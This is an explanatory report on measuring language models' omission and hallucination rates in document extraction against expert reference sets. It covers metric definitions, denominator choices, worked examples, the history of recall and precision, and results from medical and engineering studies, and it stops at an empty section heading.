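# Measuring omission and hallucination rates of language models against expert reference sets in technical documents

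## How a model's extraction is checked against an expert's list

Information extraction is the task of finding particular facts in a document and recording them in an orderly form, such as every requirement in a specification or the sample size and main result of a clinical trial. People have long done this by hand, but many now use language models. A model works much faster than a person, but it can miss facts that are in the document and return facts that are not. Researchers measure both failures by having experts do the same extraction and comparing the results.

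One or more experts read a document, such as a pump specification, and list every requirement in it. Their list is the reference set. Each entry that counts separately, such as a minimum flow rate or a noise limit, is an item. The model gets the same document and the same instruction to list every requirement, and each such query is a run. A judge, either a person or another model, then compares the two lists and decides which items match, meaning that they report the same thing.

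Matching a model's items to the experts' list takes judgement because the same part can be worded differently. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, had models list the components of machines described in patents. Their example is "front radar", "obstacle detection sensor" and "LiDAR unit", which can all refer to one part, depending on the document. If a model returns all three and the experts listed the part once, a strict judge will count one match and two extra items.

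The contents of a reference set also depend on how the experts made it. For *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction* (Schneider, Maitra and colleagues, 2026), the researchers each read the same paper, wrote down their own answers and discussed the differences until they agreed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which covers 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer, three experts answered the questions separately, and the researchers combined their answers into one. Because the experts had picked out different aspects of the papers, the combined answer held more than any one expert's. A model can omit several items from such a reference set and still cover as much as a single expert did.

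### Fixed forms and open lists

Some extraction tasks have a fixed list of fields to fill. Schneider and colleagues asked three language models for a machine-learning study's inputs, target variables, number of data points, problem type, and the models it used with their accuracies. A reader can see at once when a field is empty. The typical errors are leaving a field blank when the document gives a value and filling it in when the document gives none.

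Chen and Fleming asked for all the sensors or all the actuators (the parts that move or switch something) in a patent, without saying how many there were. They point out that a model working without a set structure has no firm criterion for when its list is complete. The person reading the output has none either, since a list of eleven sensors looks as finished as a list of fourteen.

The two kinds of task can overlap, because a single field may call for several answers. Schneider and colleagues tested language models on a paper that compared several machine-learning models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet listed them all, while ChatGPT-5 Auto gave only the best performer. ChatGPT's completeness score was 0.67, compared with 0.80 for Claude. Both filled in the field, so checking for blanks would not have revealed the omission. The test used only one paper, so the scores are weak evidence about the models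 in general.

### What the judge counts

An omission is an item in the reference set that is missing from the model's output. An item in the output that matches nothing in the reference set is unmatched output, and classifying it further requires checking the document. If the document supports the item, it is a supported addition, meaning that the experts missed it or left it out. If the document does not support it, it is a hallucination. The judge may also find a distortion, which is an item that exists in the document but that the model reports with a wrong value or meaning, such as a maximum inlet pressure of 6 bar reported as 16 bar.

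*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* uses nearly the same definitions, and its results show why it matters to go back to the document. In November 2025 the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano, all since superseded. They then checked by hand each model's free-text answers to 75 questions, 300 answers in all. Of these, 246 contained information that the experts had not given. The researchers traced it to the source paper in 237 cases and classed the other 9 as hallucinations or distortions, all from the two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. These figures count answers rather than single items, so they do not give a rate per item.

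A common-sense shorthand would have gone badly wrong here. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), a study of how models compile patients' medication lists, treats hallucination as a failure of precision and omission as a failure of recall. The two measures have simple formulas:

- recall = matches ÷ items in the reference set
- precision = matches ÷ items in the model's output
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

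The omission rate is one minus recall. One minus precision is the unmatched share of the output, which equals the hallucination rate only if every unmatched item is a hallucination. That may be nearly true when the reference set is complete, but in the 246 answers above, assuming it would have counted 237 supported additions as hallucinations.

Researchers report recall and precision together because a model can easily score high on one alone. It can reach full recall by returning every sentence of the specification as a requirement, and it will probably reach full precision if it returns only the requirement most likely to be correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model with 100% recall and 10% precision gets an F1 of 18%, while an ordinary average would give 55%.

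### A worked example

Suppose the experts list 12 requirements from the pump specification. The model returns 10, and the judge finds that 8 of them match the experts' list. The model has omitted 4 of the 12 requirements, an omission rate of 33%, and 2 of its 10 items (20%) are unmatched.

The judge now looks for the 2 unmatched items in the specification. One is a vibration limit, which the experts overlooked in a note under a table. The other, a certificate for use in explosive atmospheres, isn't in the specification. The hallucination rate is therefore 1 in 10, half the share of unmatched items. If the experts add the vibration limit to their list, the reference set grows to 13 items, and the model has found 9 of them.

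| Measure | Original list (12 items) | Corrected list (13 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 8 | 9 |
| Recall | 8/12 (67%) | 9/13 (69%) |
| Omission rate | 4/12 (33%) | 4/13 (31%) |
| Precision | 8/10 (80%) | 9/10 (90%) |
| Unmatched share | 2/10 (20%) | 1/10 (10%) |
| Hallucination rate, after checking the document | 1/10 (10%) | 1/10 (10%) |
| F1 | 73% | 78% |

Both columns use the same model output, and only the experts' list has changed. The correction can only favour the model, because it adds requirements that the model found. A requirement that both the experts and the model missed does not appear in the table.

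If the model had reported one of its 8 matching requirements with the wrong pressure, a strict judge would count this distortion twice. The experts' requirement would become a fifth omission (5/12, or 42%), and the model's version would become a third unmatched item (3/10, or 30%). Some researchers count wrong values separately instead. The choice of what to count, and what to divide it by, can change a published rate considerably.

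F1 also does not distinguish low recall from low precision. A model with a recall of 80% and a precision of 67% would have the same F1 of 73% as the model in the example, but it would have missed a fifth of the requirements instead of a third. Anyone who needs the full list should look at recall first.

### Extraction and answering from memory

This check requires a source document. If someone asks a model what requirements a cooling-water pump usually has to meet, without supplying a specification, the model answers from what it learned in training. A checker then can't count omissions, because no text determines which items belong on the list. The checker can still test whether each statement is true of the world, but that is different from testing whether the model extracted a document's contents correctly.

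An extracted item is judged only by whether the document supports it. If a model adds a non-return valve to the requirements because such pumps often have one, that is a hallucination, even if the addition is sound engineering. Copying a misprinted pressure from the specification is not a hallucination, because the figure is in the document. Schneider and colleagues also limit extraction to facts that a publication explicitly contains, and treat drawing on outside knowledge as a different task. Chen and Fleming likewise restrict their method to a closed world, in which they assume that the document holds all the relevant information.

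### Where the practice comes from

Recall and precision began as measures of library search. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) traces them to 1955, when Kent and colleagues proposed "recall" and "relevance". The second name caused confusion and was later replaced by "precision". The items at that time were whole documents. A person decided which documents in a collection were relevant to a question, and the tester counted how many of them the system had found. The tests depended on human judgement, and the earliest on record, in the early 1950s, failed because two competing groups could not agree on which documents were relevant.

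Extraction research adopted recall and precision in the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations in which research teams' programs filled in templates from short texts. For the third conference, in 1991, the template had fields such as the date and type of an attack, the perpetrators and the targets, and the scoring system compared each program's template with an answer key. Chinchor, in *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics*, describes recall as a measure of completeness and precision as a measure of accuracy. In her sample report, even templates filled in by a person reached only 85% recall and 92% precision against the key.

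The scorers' verdicts still cover most of the possible outcomes for a field in a fixed form. A field could be correct, partly correct or incorrect. It was missing if the key had a value and the program left a blank, and spurious if the program filled a field that was blank in the key. If both were blank, the scorers recorded the field as noncommittal and left it out of the rates. Two years later, Chinchor and Sundheim kept these categories in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* but made error rates the official measure. Because the scorers judged a value spurious only by comparing it with the key, it would now be called unmatched output and was not necessarily a hallucination.

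Counting small units of content in free text owes much to research on summaries. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau collected several human summaries of the same news stories, because no single summary of a set of texts is the best one. They split the summaries into units no longer than a clause, matched the units by meaning, and weighted each by the number of summaries that contained it. For example, the accusation of two Libyans in the Lockerbie bombing appeared in four summaries and got a weight of four, while the 1991 date of the indictment appeared in three and got a weight of three. Four 100-word summaries yielded between 34 and 40 distinct units, and ten yielded about 60. The list kept growing as more people contributed, which is a reason to be wary of any reference set that one expert wrote in one sitting.

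Research on language models has given far more attention to hallucination than to omission. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter searched the papers of two large conferences on language processing in 2025. At one he found 96 papers that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission"; at the other the counts were 64 and 1. A keyword search is a crude measure, but the gap is too wide to be explained by word choice. Reiter suggests that it exists partly because omissions are harder to detect. A checker can find hallucinations by splitting the output into claims and looking up each one, but to find omissions, someone who knows the field must first establish what the output should contain.

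### Why completeness matters in safety analysis

This neglect is less acceptable in safety engineering, because an operator can judge the likelihood of an accident and choose safeguards only for the hazards it has listed. Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, requires the operator of a facility to submit a safety case, a document demonstrating that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. According to NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), the underlying assessment must identify all hazards that could cause a major accident, meaning one that could kill several people. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same reasoning to safety cases for AI systems, arguing that without a systematic method, developers cannot be highly certain that they have found every significant risk.

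In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), omitting one component also omits every possible hazard that involves it. In the version that Chen and Fleming automated, a model first extracts the sensors, controllers and actuators from a system's description. A program then combines every sensor with every controller, every actuator and every way in which a control action can be unsafe, and each combination is a possible hazard to examine. The number of combinations is the product of the four counts. In their tests, it averaged 78 per patent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 220 with Qwen VL-Max, mainly because the models extracted different numbers of components. A higher number does not prove that the analysis is better, because false components add combinations just as real ones do. But omissions are harder to correct, because an engineer can see a false component and remove it, while a missing one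 does not appear in any combination.

The multiplication also means that omissions that count equally in the omission rate can remove different numbers of combinations from the analysis. For example, a pumping station with 4 sensors, 2 controllers, 3 actuators and 4 kinds of unsafe action has 96 combinations. A model that misses any one of the 9 components has an omission rate of 11%, but missing a sensor removes 24 combinations and missing a controller removes 48.

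## How the choice of formula changes the rates

The hallucination rate in the pump example was 1 in 10 because the judge divided by the number of items the model returned. Many researchers divide by something else, such as the number of fields on a form or the number of responses. They also disagree about whether a wrong value is an omission, a hallucination or both.

### Sensor descriptions from 20 papers

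In *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs* (2026), Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract descriptions of sensors from 20 research papers on exposure to air pollution and other conditions. They ran the model, since superseded, in November 2025. For each sensor, it filled in the same 38 fields, such as manufacturer and battery type, and wrote "N/A" where the paper gave no information.

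Two experts extracted the same fields by hand and judged whether each of the model's answers agreed with theirs. When their judgments differed, they went back to the paper and resolved the difference together. In a few cases, they accepted a value that the model had inferred and changed the reference set to match. In the end, they identified 36 sensors in 17 papers, and the other 3 described none. The manual work took about 39 minutes per paper, and the model took about 21 seconds.

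In the study, the model missed 7 of the 36 sensors altogether, and roughly one in seven of the values it gave belonged in a field that should have been blank. The published rates are compatible with these errors, but they make omissions seem rare and hallucinations almost absent. The study reports a precision of 88%, a recall of 93% and an F1 of 90%. The median hallucination rate per sensor was 2.63% and the mean was 3.54%.

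### What to divide by

Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues count a hallucination when the paper gives no value for a field and the model fills it in anyway. They divide by all 38 fields, so one such error gives a rate of 1/38, or 2.6%. They considered dividing by the blank fields only, but decided against it because the number of blanks varies from sensor to sensor.

For example, two sensors each have 38 fields, but the reference set leaves 30 blank for the first and 8 blank for the second. The model invents one value for each sensor. The study's formula divides by all fields, so the rate is 1/38 (2.6%) for both. Dividing by blank fields gives 1/30 (3.3%) for the first sensor and 1/8 (12.5%) for the second. If the model had invented values for all eight of the second sensor's blank fields, the rate would be 100% of blank fields but only 8/38 (21%) by the study's formula.

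In the actual study, the experts found values for only 289 of the 1,368 fields, or about 8 per sensor, and the rest were blank. The model invented 39 values for the 29 sensors it found, and the hallucination rate depends on the denominator. The last two rows are estimates that assume these 29 sensors had the average number of blank fields.

| Divided by | Number | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
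| All fields | 1,102 | 3.5% |
| Blank fields | about 870 | about 4.5% |
| Values that the model gave | about 270 | about 14% |

The first rate is useful for predicting how many false entries a form will contain, here 1.3 per sensor. The second measures how often the model fills in a blank. Someone who reads only the completed fields and wants to know how many to distrust needs the third, which is also the closest to the rate in the pump example.

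All three exclude false values in fields that the paper does report. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of complex forms, also counts a hallucination only when a model fills in a field that should be empty. By this definition, a model can't hallucinate on a form where every field has a value in the document.

Blank fields can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A program that wrote "N/A" everywhere would agree with the experts on 79% of the fields in the sensor study. *Bundesrecht* (2026), a resource for extracting references to German statutes, shows the effect with two measures. The stricter one requires the whole set of values in a row to match, but it counts a row as correct if both the annotation and the extraction are empty. Under this measure, the field with the highest match rate is *Buchstabe*, the letter of a subclause, which has only 29 annotated values. The second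 measure ignores rows where both are empty.

### Where a wrong value goes

Under the sensor study's written definitions, an invented value in a blank field is a false positive, which lowers precision. A wrong value in a reported field, such as the wrong manufacturer, is a false negative, which lowers recall but not precision.

Suppose a paper reports ten fields, and the model gets six right, gets four wrong, and adds no values for fields the paper doesn't report. If the formula doesn't count wrong values as false positives, precision is 6/6, or 100%, and the hallucination rate is zero, even though four of the ten values are false. Recall is 60%, the same as if the model had left those four fields empty. Empty fields would be much safer, because an engineer can see a blank and look up the value.

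Other researchers treat wrong values differently. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026), which covers the extraction of course names, grades and credits, compares the output and the reference set as sets of strings, so a misread grade counts twice, like the wrong pressure in the pump example. *Trial Files*, on summaries of clinical trials, defines a hallucination as "any fabricated, incorrect, or unsupported statement", so a wrong sample size counts as one.

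Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, count wrong values separately from omissions and hallucinations. They tested six openly available models on 90 papers about growing two crops together. Their completeness rate is the share of reference values for which the model gave any value, and their factual rate is the share of the model's values for which the reference set has any value. Neither rate depends on whether the two values agree, which they measure with a separate similarity score.

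*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, counts every single-value field towards both precision and recall, and gives credit for a field correctly left blank. A wrong or missing value therefore lowers both measures equally.

These rules give very different results for the same output. Suppose a form has 20 fields and the document gives values for 10 of them. The model gets 6 of those right and 3 wrong, and leaves 1 blank. It also fills in 2 of the 10 fields that should be blank.

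| Treatment of the 3 wrong values | Omission rate | Share of output counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions only (Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues) | 4/10 (40%) | 2/8 (25%) |
| Omissions and false positives (*Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*) | 4/10 (40%) | 5/11 (45%) |
| Hallucinations only (*Trial Files*) | 1/10 (10%) | 5/11 (45%) |
| A separate kind of error (Lu and colleagues) | 1/10 (10%) | 2/11 (18%) |
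| Errors on both sides, with correct blanks counted as matches (Zhang and colleagues) | 6/20 (30%) | 6/20 (30%) |

Keeping the errors separate is most informative, provided readers see all the scores. Lu and colleagues pair each record in the output with a record in the reference set, no matter how different they are. An entirely invented record could therefore have perfect factual and completeness rates if it filled in the same fields as its partner. To guard against this, they multiply the factual rate by the similarity score before combining it with completeness. The 20-field form would then score 68%, compared with an F1 of 57% if wrong values counted against both precision and recall.

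The scores in the sensor study don't follow its own definitions. For the only sensor in one paper, the table gives an accuracy of 0.89, which means 4 disagreements in 38 fields. It also gives a hallucination rate of zero, so all four errors must be in fields that the paper reported. They should have lowered recall, but the table gives a recall of 1.00 for this sensor and every other sensor that the model found. Precision always equals accuracy. Counting every agreement, including correct blanks, as a true positive and every disagreement as a false positive would produce these scores.

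The table contains 31 such errors, excluding one paper listed with more hallucinated fields than its accuracy allows. The seven missed sensors probably account for about 56 more reported values. If all of these count as omissions, recall over the 289 reported values is about 70%.

### Rates that combine both errors

Some researchers put omissions and hallucinations into a single number. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The models had to answer from memory, so the results aren't error rates for extraction, but the formulas work for any list. M is the set of matching names, H the names that the model gave wrongly, and U the true authors that it left out. The bars mean "the number of":

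- combined rate = (|H| + |U|) ÷ (|M| + |H| + |U|)
- hallucination-only rate = |H| ÷ (|M| + |H|)
- omission-only rate = |U| ÷ (|M| + |U|)

Zhong and colleagues use the combined rate as their main "hallucination rate", even though it includes omissions. A model that names three of a paper's five authors and invents nobody gets 40%. They also try two other formulas. The first divides the number of matches by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. The second is the harmonic mean of the hallucination-only and omission-only rates, which is zero whenever either of them is zero. In one of their examples, a model that finds all of a paper's three authors but adds five false names gets 62.5% on the combined rate and 0% on the harmonic mean.

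A paper could report any of four figures as "the hallucination rate" for the pump output, which had 8 matches, 2 unmatched items and 4 omissions. If both unmatched items count as false, as they do in these formulas, the hallucination-only rate is 20%, the harmonic rate is 25%, the rate based on the longer list is 33%, and the combined rate is 43%.

Zhong and colleagues found that the hallucination-only and omission-only rates were almost equal. They sorted the papers into 13 groups by number of citations and averaged the rates over the three models. The two rates differed by 0.7 percentage points on average and by at most 2.2. They conclude that models are generally uncertain about little-known papers and therefore invent and omit authors at nearly the same rate.

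Arithmetic explains at least part of this. If the model's list is as long as the true list, then |M| + |H| = |M| + |U|, so |H| = |U| and the two rates must be equal. If nothing matches, both rates are 100%, however long the model's list is.

The second reason probably explains most of the similarity between the two rates for obscure papers. In the seven least-cited groups, both rates were about 90% or higher, so they could not differ by much. The first reason applies less well, because the lists often had different lengths. For papers with one author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false, so the hallucination rate was about 92% and the omission rate about 80%. For papers with 11 or more authors, they gave 10.0 names on average, of which 7.0 were false, so the hallucination rate was 70% and the omission rate at least 73%. These gaps have opposite signs, so they partly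 cancel in an average over all papers.

In the most-cited group, the two rates could easily have differed but were nearly equal, at 23.9% and 24.3%, likely because the lists were about the right length. The prompt also required a list of names, with no option to decline. A model that can decline will produce fewer false names without producing more correct ones, so its two rates will diverge. These results therefore give no reason to expect equal rates in extraction, where a model can stop early or list too much.

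### Errors per item and per response

Researchers also report the share of whole responses that contain at least one error. This share rises with response length even if the error rate per item stays the same. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences that models wrote for clinical notes. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, which would make the share of affected notes lower.

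*HalluCXR* (2026) found that longer responses from models that interpret chest X-rays were generally more likely to contain a hallucination. Hallucinations appeared in 97.3% of responses in the longest fifth, compared with 34.6% in the second-shortest fifth. The shortest fifth was an exception at 59.1%, which the researchers attribute to one model with short outputs.

The choice between the two rates can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four older models. A slightly smaller share of claims were false for OpenAI o3 than for GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of o3's responses contained a major false claim (22.0% against 20.6%). o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8). Length may not fully explain the reversal, since the second rate counts only major errors.

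The choice of formula also affects how much a new version appears to improve. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. For GPT-5.5, thezvi's *GPT 5.5* quotes OpenAI's figure that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, while karozieminski puts the improvement for whole responses at 3%. Both writers note that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer.

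OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a factual error rate per response but not per claim. The rate is slightly lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. Sol also wrote shorter answers in the card's health tests, so some of the improvement may come from making fewer claims.

### Averaging over documents or pooling the items

The 93% recall in the sensor study is an average over 17 papers, each with equal weight. The model's recall was 100% in 15 of them, 25% in another (two of eight sensors) and 50% in the last (one of two). Across all the papers combined, the model found 29 of 36 sensors, or 81%. The omission rate is therefore 7% when averaged by paper and 19% when the sensors are pooled, because six of the seven missed sensors were in the same paper.

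The same study averages its hallucination rate over sensors, which gives 3.5%. Averaging over papers would give 2.6%. One paper with four sensors accounts for 16 of the 39 invented values, and averaging over sensors gives that paper four times the weight of a paper with one sensor.

An average over documents estimates how well the model will do on the next document, if that document resembles the sample. A rate pooled over all items estimates what share of the entries will be missing from a database built from the model's output. The average can hide failures on documents with many items, which are often the hardest. Publishing the pooled rate as well takes only one more line in a table.

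Either formula also needs a rule for runs that produce nothing. Lu and colleagues compared a single prompt with two more elaborate methods. They included a paper if at least one method had produced an output file for it, and counted a failure by another method as an empty output. Under this rule, the single prompt scored highest for all six models, but it did so for only four when they limited the comparison to papers for which all three methods had returned records.

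### What counts as one item

"The pump shall deliver 40 cubic metres per hour at 6 bar and 20°C" can be counted as one requirement or as three values. If the model gets only the temperature wrong, the error rate is 100% in the first case and 33% in the second. Larger items are harder to get right because every part must be correct. If each value has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a record of ten values has a 60% chance of being entirely right.

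*HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on cold spray (a way of coating surfaces with metal particles), counts whole experiments. On 20 articles that the researchers labelled by hand, the model's precision was 89.61% and its recall 86.25%. These figures correspond to 69 matches among 77 extracted experiments and 80 in the reference set. The researchers found that many unmatched experiments contained real measurements that the model had grouped or filtered wrongly. Counting single measurements would have turned many of these errors into matches. Counting experiments is fairer if the user needs to know which measurements belong together, but the unmatched share is not a hallucination rate.

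Repetition can also lower the rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves in a theoretical setting that a model can have a low hallucination rate even if a large share of its distinct outputs are false, because it may repeat the true ones more often. In a list of 8 true and 2 false requirements, the hallucination rate is 20%. If the model states each true requirement twice, the rate falls to 2/18, or 11%, without adding any information. Judges should therefore remove duplicates before counting.

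### Silence, verbosity and F1

A model can trade one error for the other without going to the extremes of returning nothing or copying out every sentence.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a way to stop a model from mentioning objects that aren't in a picture. The method reduced hallucinations, but the average caption shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. The researchers acknowledge that a model can score better on their hallucination measure by mentioning fewer objects. They still found fewer hallucinations when they compared captions under the same length limit, but their method's captions were shorter even then. Part of the improvement may be real, but the test can't show how much.

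Declining to answer can also lower a model's error rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a test of short factual questions in which gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, while o4-mini declined 1%. The first model's error rate could therefore be at most 48%, regardless of how accurate its answers were.

Longer answers have an advantage when the score rewards coverage. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, gives points for meeting a list of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore subtracts points for length in its GPT-5.6 card, which also includes the original scores and average answer lengths. GPT-5.1, whose answers average 4,222 characters, has the highest original score of the eight models (64.2) but the lowest adjusted score (50.9).

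F1 hides this trade-off because it doesn't distinguish low recall from low precision. Suppose a specification contains 100 requirements. One model returns 50 items, 49 of them correct, and another returns 194, 96 of them correct. Both have an F1 of 65%, but the first omits 51 requirements and adds one false item, while the second omits 4 and adds 98. Which is worse depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

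The omission and hallucination rates show how two versions of a model differ, and the length of the output helps to explain the difference. If a new version has a lower hallucination rate but returns half as many items, it may be leaving more out. If it returns the same number of distinct items, true items have probably replaced false ones. A reader can calculate recall, precision, F1 and all five of Zhong and colleagues' rates from the number of matches and the lengths of the output and reference lists. For a fixed form, the reader also needs the number of wrong values and the number of fields that the document leaves blank.

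## What direct comparisons with experts have found

Many direct comparisons come from medicine, because researchers there already extract data by hand for systematic reviews, which bring together all the studies on one question. Usually two people fill in the same form for each study and resolve any disagreements, so a reference set exists before anyone tests a model.

### Missing data in sepsis studies

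In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 36 studies behind a Japanese guideline on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each study, the models filled in 14 background fields, such as the eligibility criteria, and a varying number of outcome fields, such as deaths in each group. Two reviewers judged each answer against the guideline group's own extraction, which they corrected where the original paper showed it to be wrong. The researchers ran the models in May and June 2024 and finished checking in January 2026, when newer models had replaced all three.

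Missing or incorrect data made up 91.4% of the errors. Fabricated data made up between 0.7% and 14.4%, depending on the model and the kind of field. These percentages are shares of errors, not error rates. A model with one fabrication among two errors has the same fabrication share as a model with 100 among 200.

Oami and colleagues also published counts, so readers can calculate rates. The table covers the 208 outcome fields in the first of three sessions, with the standard prompt.

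| Model | Errors | Missing, share of errors | Missing, share of fields | Fabricated, share of errors | Fabricated, share of fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 77 | 81% | 30% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 31 | 84% | 13% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 95% | 65% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Claude fabricated two values and Gemini one, but fabrications made up about nine times as large a share of Claude's errors because Claude made fewer errors overall. Gemini left out 136 values and Claude 26, although missing data made up similar shares of their errors, at 95% and 84%. If some of the 208 fields had no value in the paper, the true omission rates are higher than those calculated from all 208.

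The models did better on background fields, missing 3% to 9% of them in the same session and fabricating 0.2% to 2.2%. But the scoring was lenient. A background field counted as free of error if about 80% of its information was right, so a list of five eligibility criteria could lack one and still pass.

The researchers also asked each model to look for problems in its answer and improve it, but this did not consistently reduce omissions. In the first session, Gemini's missing outcome values fell from 136 to 73, while ChatGPT's rose from 62 to 77 and Claude's from 26 to 41.

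### Newer models on similar forms

*Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports that a system built on OpenAI's o3, which has since been superseded, had a recall (sensitivity) of 74.9% and a precision of 75.7%. The system's developers considered it useful for extracting text but not accurate enough for numbers.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) got better results with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients, with 48 fields per study. Two medical students built the reference set, and a resident in orthopaedic surgery verified it and graded the models' answers. The grading was strict enough that if a study gave a mean, a standard deviation and a range, an answer without the range was only partly correct. Even so, each model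 got about 85% of the 384 fields fully right, and most errors were omitted details, especially about the operations.

The researchers hoped that each model would make up for the other's mistakes. They state that at least one was fully right in 365 fields (95.1%), but the categories in their table add up to 339 (88.3%), which leaves 45 fields where neither model was fully right. If two models with these error rates made independent errors, both would fail in only about 8 fields. The two models evidently tend to fail on the same fields, so a second model catches fewer errors than its accuracy suggests.

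Comparing the answers of two models can still be useful as a filter. According to the review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, single models extract data with about 80% accuracy. When GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both much older models, gave the same answer, it was correct 94% of the time, and the hallucination rate fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. A person has to settle every disagreement between the models.

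Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues ran a larger test in February 2026, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (2026). Four models each filled in 22 fields for each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging, or 2,002 fields per model. Three reviewers from an earlier study supplied the reference values, and two reviewers rechecked them all against the papers. An omission here is an answer of "not reported" where the reference set has a value.

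| Model | Exact matches | Omissions | Other mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.4% | 92 (4.6%) | 781 (39.0%) |
| Sonar Pro | 52.1% | 80 (4.0%) | 878 (43.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 26 (1.3%) | 949 (47.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.5% | 101 (5.0%) | 971 (48.5%) |

The mismatches overstate the models' errors because, after some standardising of abbreviations and numbers, the scoring required each answer to match the reference value character by character. Every model scored 0% on the field for a paper's main performance result, often because it wrote a decimal where the reference set had a percentage, or gave several values instead of one. When the researchers accepted equivalent answers, the models had found the result in 89% to 98% of papers. The journal name matched in only about a third of papers, although the models could probably read it. Other fields, such as the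 risk that test data had leaked into training, required a judgement about the study's methods.

The omission counts are easier to trust, because "not reported" is easy to recognise. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always gave a value, so it had the fewest omissions but more mismatches than Gemini or Sonar Pro. The researchers did not count hallucinations, so some of the mismatches may be invented values in fields that should have been blank.

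Missing values were the main type of error in outcome fields in the sepsis study, but they were at most 11% of errors here. The exact-match rule probably added well over a hundred mismatches per model that a person would have accepted, which reduced the omissions' share of the total. The smaller share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models now omit fewer values and get more of them wrong.

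Schneider and colleagues score answers in a fixed order to separate different kinds of failure. The judge first checks whether the answer follows the instructions, has the requested structure and keeps to the document (compliance), then whether it includes all the required information (completeness), and finally whether it agrees with the experts' values (correctness). On the one paper they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.00 for compliance but 0.87 for correctness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.60 for compliance and 1.00 for correctness. Claude had left the study's inputs out of its table, which its correctness score did not reflect.

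The separation isn't perfect, since the missing inputs lowered Claude's completeness as well as its compliance. In a second round, each model received the other two models' answers and could revise its own. Gemini's correctness rose to 1.00, but its compliance fell to 0.60. The paper gives two completeness scores for Claude in this round, 0.93 and 1.00, so the size of its gain is unclear.

### Patient records

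Facts are harder to extract from a patient's file than from a paper, because they can be anywhere in hundreds of notes. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) compared MedGemma 3 and Llama 3.3, both small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, with a clinician's labels for the files of 38 patients. Each file typically held about 280 notes. Averaged over 12 variables, such as smoking history and date of diagnosis, sensitivity was 59.3% for MedGemma and 50.4% for Llama.

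MedGemma's omission rate was therefore about 41%, but three variables account for much of it. Neither model extracted any value for these three, and the researchers entered zeros. MedGemma's sensitivity averages 79% over the other nine variables, so a hospital that had its staff extract the three missed variables could expect an omission rate nearer 21% from the model on the rest.

The researchers report a hallucination rate of 1.2%, because MedGemma supplied a value where the reference set had none in 13 of 1,063 possible combinations of variable and value. As in the sensor study, the denominator is large, and a wrong value doesn't count as a hallucination if the reference set has a value for that variable. MedGemma's precision averaged 85% over the nine variables, so roughly 15% of the values it gave did not match the clinician's.

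People made many errors too. In the second part of the study, four clinicians who searched the files by hand agreed with the reference set on 68% of 207 entries. When they corrected MedGemma's output instead, they agreed on 89%. These figures cover a somewhat different set of variables from the model's own scores, but they show that the realistic alternative to a model, a person working in a hurry, also makes errors.

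### Lists of records and relations

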